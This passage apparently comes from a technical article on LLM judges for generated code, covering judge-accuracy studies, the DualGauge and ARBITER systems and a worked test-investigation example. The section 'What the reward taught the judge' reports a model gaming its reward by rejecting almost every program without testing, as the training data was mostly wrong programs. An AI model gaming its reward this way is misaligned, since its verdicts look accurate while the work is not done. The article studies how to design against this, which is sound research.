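Further checking is the only response that can tell a bad test from a shared bug. In the example it takes 190 checks instead of 1,000, because the judge can skip tests that at least one candidate passes. The last row of the table assumes that a check is equally reliable whether or not the candidates share a bug. If the checker makes the same mistake about the task that caused the shared bug, it will throw out all 90 correct tests, and the result will be much the same as deletion despite the extra checks.

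A check on the judge's test should use evidence that doesn't come from the same reading of the task as the test, such as a worked example, a direct verification of the answer or a program from another model. If these sources disagree or none is available, the judge can withhold its verdict. This leaves the task undecided but avoids presenting a guess as a result.

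## Studies of judges and people investigating a failure

The example with 190 disputed tests assumed that whoever checks a test is right 90% of the time. Studies that come close to measuring this skill mostly report lower rates, at least on difficult cases. In some, a model or a person could only read the test, while in others the judge could run code.

### Choosing between two test cases

In one *CodeJudgeBench* task, the judge sees a problem statement and two test cases with different inputs. Only one test case has the correct expected output, and the judge has to pick it without seeing a program or running any code.

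The wrong outputs are mistakes that models actually made. The researchers gave three models inputs from LiveCodeBench, asked them for the outputs, and compared their answers with the benchmark's own. They kept only problems on which the models had produced both right and wrong outputs, which left 840 pairs. Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order. A judge that guessed would score 50%.

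| Judge | Easy pairs | Medium pairs | Hard pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 90% | 69% | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 97% | 93% | 65% | 77% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 99% | 89% | 61% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 77% | 51% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 63% | 42% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 60% | 46% | 53% |

The researchers set the difficulty levels by how many of the stronger judges got each pair right, so the scores on hard pairs are low partly because of how the levels were defined. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well do better.

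A judge in this task knows that exactly one expected output is right. When a test fails, the judge also has two outputs to choose between, the expected one and the candidate's, but both may be wrong. Comparing them side by side probably still helps. In the benchmark's code task, judges that scored each program separately from one to five gave the right and the wrong program the same score in 37% to 60% of cases.

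The order of the two answers in the comparison changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. The 2026 version of *CodeJudgeBench* found that variable names and misleading comments also swayed judges of code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report that judges were still prone to bias when told to write test cases before scoring. A careful investigator would therefore hide which output came from the candidate, ask the judge to compare the outputs in both orders, and treat the result as undecided if the verdict changes.

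### Programmers judging assertions

People also find wrong tests hard to spot. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions from HumanEval, along with a description and a postcondition for each function. A postcondition is an assertion that should hold for every correct output. Older OpenAI models had written the postconditions, and half of those in the study were wrong.

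The participants had to assume the function was correct and say whether the postcondition described it correctly. They recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not their answer was right. More experienced programmers did no better.

At these rates, a programmer's approval would be weak evidence that a test is right. On the easy task from the probability models, 145 programs failed their test, and 100 of those tests were wrong. Programmers as accurate as those in the study would reject 49 of the 100 wrong tests and about 12 of the 45 right ones. Of the 84 tests they approved, 51 (61%) would be wrong.

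One function in the study returns the numbers that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The wrong postcondition required the result to keep any repeats from the first list, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this postcondition recognised it as wrong, though running the function on a list with a repeated number would have exposed the error.

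Participants also sometimes failed to accept correct postconditions. For a function that matches brackets, 82% recognised that the wrong postcondition was wrong, but only 18% recognised that the correct one was correct.

Most of the postconditions came with a comment explaining them. Comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they described the postcondition exactly. When a comment left out one of the postcondition's conditions, participants were right 54.3% of the time, significantly less often than with an exact comment. They were also more confident than with no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99). A judge's explanation of its own test could mislead a reviewer in the same way if it leaves out the condition that is wrong.

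Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five postconditions each. Eleven of the 50 answers were wrong, including seven of the 12 for which the programmer relied at least partly on intuition. When programmers thought a postcondition was wrong, they usually worked through an input that would break it, but mostly to confirm their suspicion. Someone who finds a wrong assertion plausible may never try such an input.

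Unlike the participants in this exercise, someone investigating a real failure doesn't know that the code is correct, which makes the job harder. But a failed test gives the investigator a specific input and output to check, while the participants had to judge a general rule and find their own examples.

### Sorting out failures to run

Some failures need no judgment about outputs because the program never ran properly. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DUALGAUGE*, built a system that tries to remove these failures before scoring. Its 307 tasks describe what a program should do without naming a function or a command, so one model may write a command-line tool and another a web server. DualGauge uses a language model to work out how to run each program:

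1. The model reads the candidate and writes a script that starts it, passes it the input and collects the output.
2. It runs the script on one test in an isolated environment.
3. If the run fails, it decides whether the fault lies in the environment, the script or the candidate's code.
4. It repairs faults in the environment or the script and tries again, but it never repairs the candidate.
5. Once the program runs, DualGauge uses the same environment and script for all the remaining tests.

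For `top_letter`, a missing Python package would be a fault in the environment, and a script that called `topletter` would be a fault in the harness. If the candidate's file didn't import `Counter`, the fault would be in the code. Adding the import would make the program run, but the judge would then be scoring a different program.

Measured against human labels, the part of DualGauge that runs the programs had a precision of 96% and a recall of 86%. It rarely accepted an unreliable run but failed to get some usable programs running.

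Some environment faults still affected the scores. Patir and colleagues reviewed 120 failed C++ programs by hand and found real faults in 96. Another 22 failed because the environment lacked a library, and two because of faults in DualGauge itself. One failure in five was therefore not caused by the program, though C++ programs depend more heavily on such libraries than programs in the other two languages tested.

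Faulty programs were also hard to tell apart from unclear tasks. In 14 of 15 sampled functional-test failures, the program returned its answer in the wrong form, for example wrapped in extra structure, rather than computing it wrongly. DualGauge counts these against the program, although Patir and colleagues acknowledge that the task descriptions don't specify such details.

DualGauge has no category for a wrong expected output because people reviewed its tests in advance. A judge that writes its own tests also has to consider that the expected output may be wrong.

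### A judge that has to break the program

ARBITER does consider it, since its reward in training depends mainly on finding an input that really breaks the program. A review by ARBITER has four steps:

1. ARBITER reads the problem and the candidate, and runs its own tests, sometimes against a slow solution that it writes itself.
2. It decides whether to accept the program or reject it for a particular kind of failure, such as a wrong answer or a timeout.
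3. It submits the verdict with a short diagnosis. If it rejects a program that compiles, it also submits a few lines of code that print one input meant to break the program.
4. A hidden checker tests whether the input is legal, runs the candidate and a reference solution on it, and decides whether the candidate fails.

During the review, ARBITER doesn't receive the result of the last step. It also doesn't have to submit an expected output, because the reference solution supplies one. A miscalculation can still lead ARBITER to reject a correct program, but it can't make the checker confirm a false counterexample.

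In one review, the problem asked for an array in which certain stretches had a given minimum or maximum. The program used zero to mean "no minimum given", so it ignored a real minimum of zero. ARBITER tested it with an input that required an array of length one with a minimum of zero. The program printed −1 instead of an array containing just 0. Before rejecting the program, ARBITER confirmed that the problem allowed this input and that the one-element array was a valid answer. The program had received full marks on the official contest tests.

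Deng and colleagues tested ARBITER on 900 programs that five models and five people wrote for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. A third of the programs were correct. With the same tools, training raised the model's verdict accuracy from 71.41% to 87.41%. Rejecting every program would have scored 66.7%, only slightly below the untrained model.

Counterexample success, the share of wrong programs that failed on the judge's input, rose from 40.61% to 62.67%. This measure also covers 1,525 faulty programs from another collection, UOJ-Bench. The next table covers only the 900 Olympiad programs, and its middle column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

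| Problems and judge | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, before training | 82% | 6% | 79% |
| Easy, after training | 85% | 1% | 97% |
| Hard, before training | 61% | 21% | 46% |
| Hard, after training | 67% | 7% | 79% |

Training reduced false acceptance far more than false rejection. On the hard problems, ARBITER still failed to accept a third of the correct programs. Among larger models judging without tools, GPT-5.5 failed to accept about 20% of those programs and Claude Opus 4.8 about 32%.

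How often a judge rejects correct programs also depends on which programs it is given. ARBITER rejected 11% to 12% of the correct programs when Deng and colleagues used it to choose among programs written by two Qwen models, but only 3% to 4% when they used it to guide revisions.

A judge can have high verdict accuracy just because it rejects nearly every program. Every program in UOJ-Bench is wrong, and the untrained model without tools correctly rejected about 87% of them. But its inputs broke only 11% to 17% of the programs. On the hard Olympiad problems, the same model accepted only 25% of the correct programs.

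### What the reward taught the judge

Deng and colleagues first rewarded only the verdict, and ARBITER nearly stopped testing. Its tool use fell from 4.9 calls per review to less than one. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. In the training data, 85% of the programs were wrong, so a judge could be right 85% of the time by rejecting every program without running any tests.

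The final reward gives little credit for an unsupported rejection. For a wrong program that compiles, it is the sum of these parts:

| What ARBITER achieves | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rejects the program | 0.05 |
| Submits code that runs and prints an input | 0.05 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 |
| The input breaks the program | 0.75 |
| Names the right kind of failure | 0.05 |

Accepting a correct program earns the full 1.00 without further evidence, because no input can prove a program correct. This encourages ARBITER to accept a program when its search finds no bug. Its remaining false rejections therefore probably come more from misidentifying correct code as buggy than from rejecting programs when uncertain.

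Deng and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever the judge accepted a wrong program. They compared two early versions of ARBITER on the 900 Olympiad programs, and their percentages convert into these counts:

| Training | Correct programs accepted (of 300) | Wrong programs accepted (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 241 | 48 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 207 | 31 |

The penalty prevented 17 false acceptances but also led the judge to reject 34 correct programs. It makes rejection the better choice when the judge is unsure about a program. This trade-off suits someone with many candidate programs better than someone with only one. Deng and colleagues left the penalty out of the final ARBITER.

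### Without the hidden checker

The hidden checker is used only for training and evaluation. It needs a reference solution, an input validator and sometimes an output checker, and someone who had these would have little need for ARBITER to judge the program. In ordinary use, ARBITER returns a verdict, a diagnosis and an input that nobody has confirmed.

On hard problems, ARBITER submitted inputs against about 388 wrong programs and broke 333 of them. It also failed to accept about 69 correct programs, which no legal input can break. If it submitted inputs against nearly all of those 69, about 73% of all its inputs were real counterexamples. With the same error rates, that share would be only about 20% if 90% of the candidates were correct.

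A user can confirm some of these inputs without a reference solution. If an input makes the program crash or run out of time, the user can see the failure by running the program, and only has to check that the input is legal and the harness works. A claimed wrong answer takes more work to confirm, because the user has to determine the correct answer.

The user can also check ARBITER's diagnosis. Three competitive programmers reviewed 400 of these diagnoses and judged 332 correct, including 163 that identified a real bug. Another 37 attributed the failure to a program that had full marks on the official tests and no confirmed counterexample. Among programs that compiled, ARBITER's input made the program fail for 72% of the correct diagnoses and 10% of the incorrect or empty ones. A confirmed counterexample is therefore a good sign that the diagnosis is right, but it doesn't prove every claim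 in the diagnosis.

Wrong feedback can lead a model to break working code, as the audits showed, but ARBITER's feedback helped on balance. Deng and colleagues had two models revise programs for up to eight rounds. Both models scored higher at every difficulty level with ARBITER's verdict and diagnosis than with the official verdict and score. Showing the diagnosis usually helped more than showing the code for the counterexample. The comparison limited the number of official submissions but not computation, and ARBITER's reviews used extra computation.

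ARBITER also did well at choosing among candidate programs. Given 64 programs per LiveCodeBench problem from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, it chose a correct one 82.6% of the time after reviewing each program once. A perfect judge would have reached 86.3% on the same programs. Ma and colleagues had reported 73.7% for voting with their trained inputs, but Deng and colleagues generated new programs and didn't match the amount of computation, so part of the gap may have other causes.

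### Investigating one failing test

No study described here tests a complete procedure for investigating a single failure, but their results suggest a sensible order of work. Suppose a judge without a reference solution has six candidates for the `top_letter` task and runs this test on one of them:

```python
assert top_letter("bookkeeper") == "o"
```

Python stops and reports that `Counter` is not defined.

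The judge checks the harness first, because the result is meaningless until the candidate's code runs as submitted. The candidate's own file contains the import, so the judge must have lost it when copying the function. The judge then loads the whole file and tries the word "a", which has only one possible answer. The program returns "a", so the harness now works at least for a simple case. When the judge reruns the original test, the program returns "e" and the assertion fails.

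Next the judge checks the input against the task's limits. The task allows any word of one or more lowercase letters, so "bookkeeper" is legal. If the input had been empty, the judge would have dropped the test here, whatever the program did with it.

The judge then works out the output again using a different method, because asking the same model whether "o" is right can bias it toward agreeing, and counting the same way may repeat the mistake. Sorting the letters gives b, e, e, e, k, k, o, o, p, r, where e occurs three times and no other letter occurs more than twice.

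The judge can now check both outputs against the task's wording, which asks for a letter that occurs at least as often as any other. The letter o fails this requirement. The letter e meets it, and no other letter ties with e, so e is the only right answer. Sorting the letters and rereading the task help the judge avoid miscounts and misreadings.

On a harder problem, the judge might use an exhaustive search as the second route, with a smaller input if necessary, or check a proposed answer directly, as ARBITER did with the one-element array. In another review, ARBITER solved a small version of its input by listing every possibility before it relied on the full-sized one.

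The judge can also compare the candidate's answer with those of other programs. Two of the six candidates return "e" and four return "o", so a majority vote would mark the candidate wrong. Before relying on that vote, the judge should find out why the four disagree with the count. It runs them on "banana" and they return "b", which occurs only once. All four look for the longest unbroken run of a letter, so their agreement comes from one shared mistake and is weaker evidence than the sorted letters.

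The judge concludes that the test is wrong. It can drop the test, or correct the expected output to "e" and note the reason. If it corrects the test, it should rerun all six candidates so that they are judged on the same test. The four longest-run programs fail the corrected test, and the candidate under investigation passes. This clears the candidate of the original failure but doesn't show that it is correct on other inputs.

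The same checks can lead to other decisions:

| What the judge finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The harness still doesn't run the candidate as submitted | Give no verdict until it does |
| The input is illegal | Drop the test |
| Only the expected output breaks the task's rules | Correct or drop the test |
| Only the candidate's output breaks the rules | Blame the code |
| Both outputs break the rules | Blame the code and correct the test |
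| Both outputs are acceptable | Replace the exact comparison with an output checker |
| The task is unclear, or the evidence conflicts | Abstain |

The judge may have to abstain even after careful work. The task statement may leave open which answers are acceptable, for example by not mentioning ties. On a difficult contest problem, the judge may have no second way to find the answer, or its slow solution may disagree with its own reasoning. It can then mark the test as unresolved and check whether the verdict changes without it. If so, the judge should withhold the verdict and report the input, both outputs and the question it could not settle.
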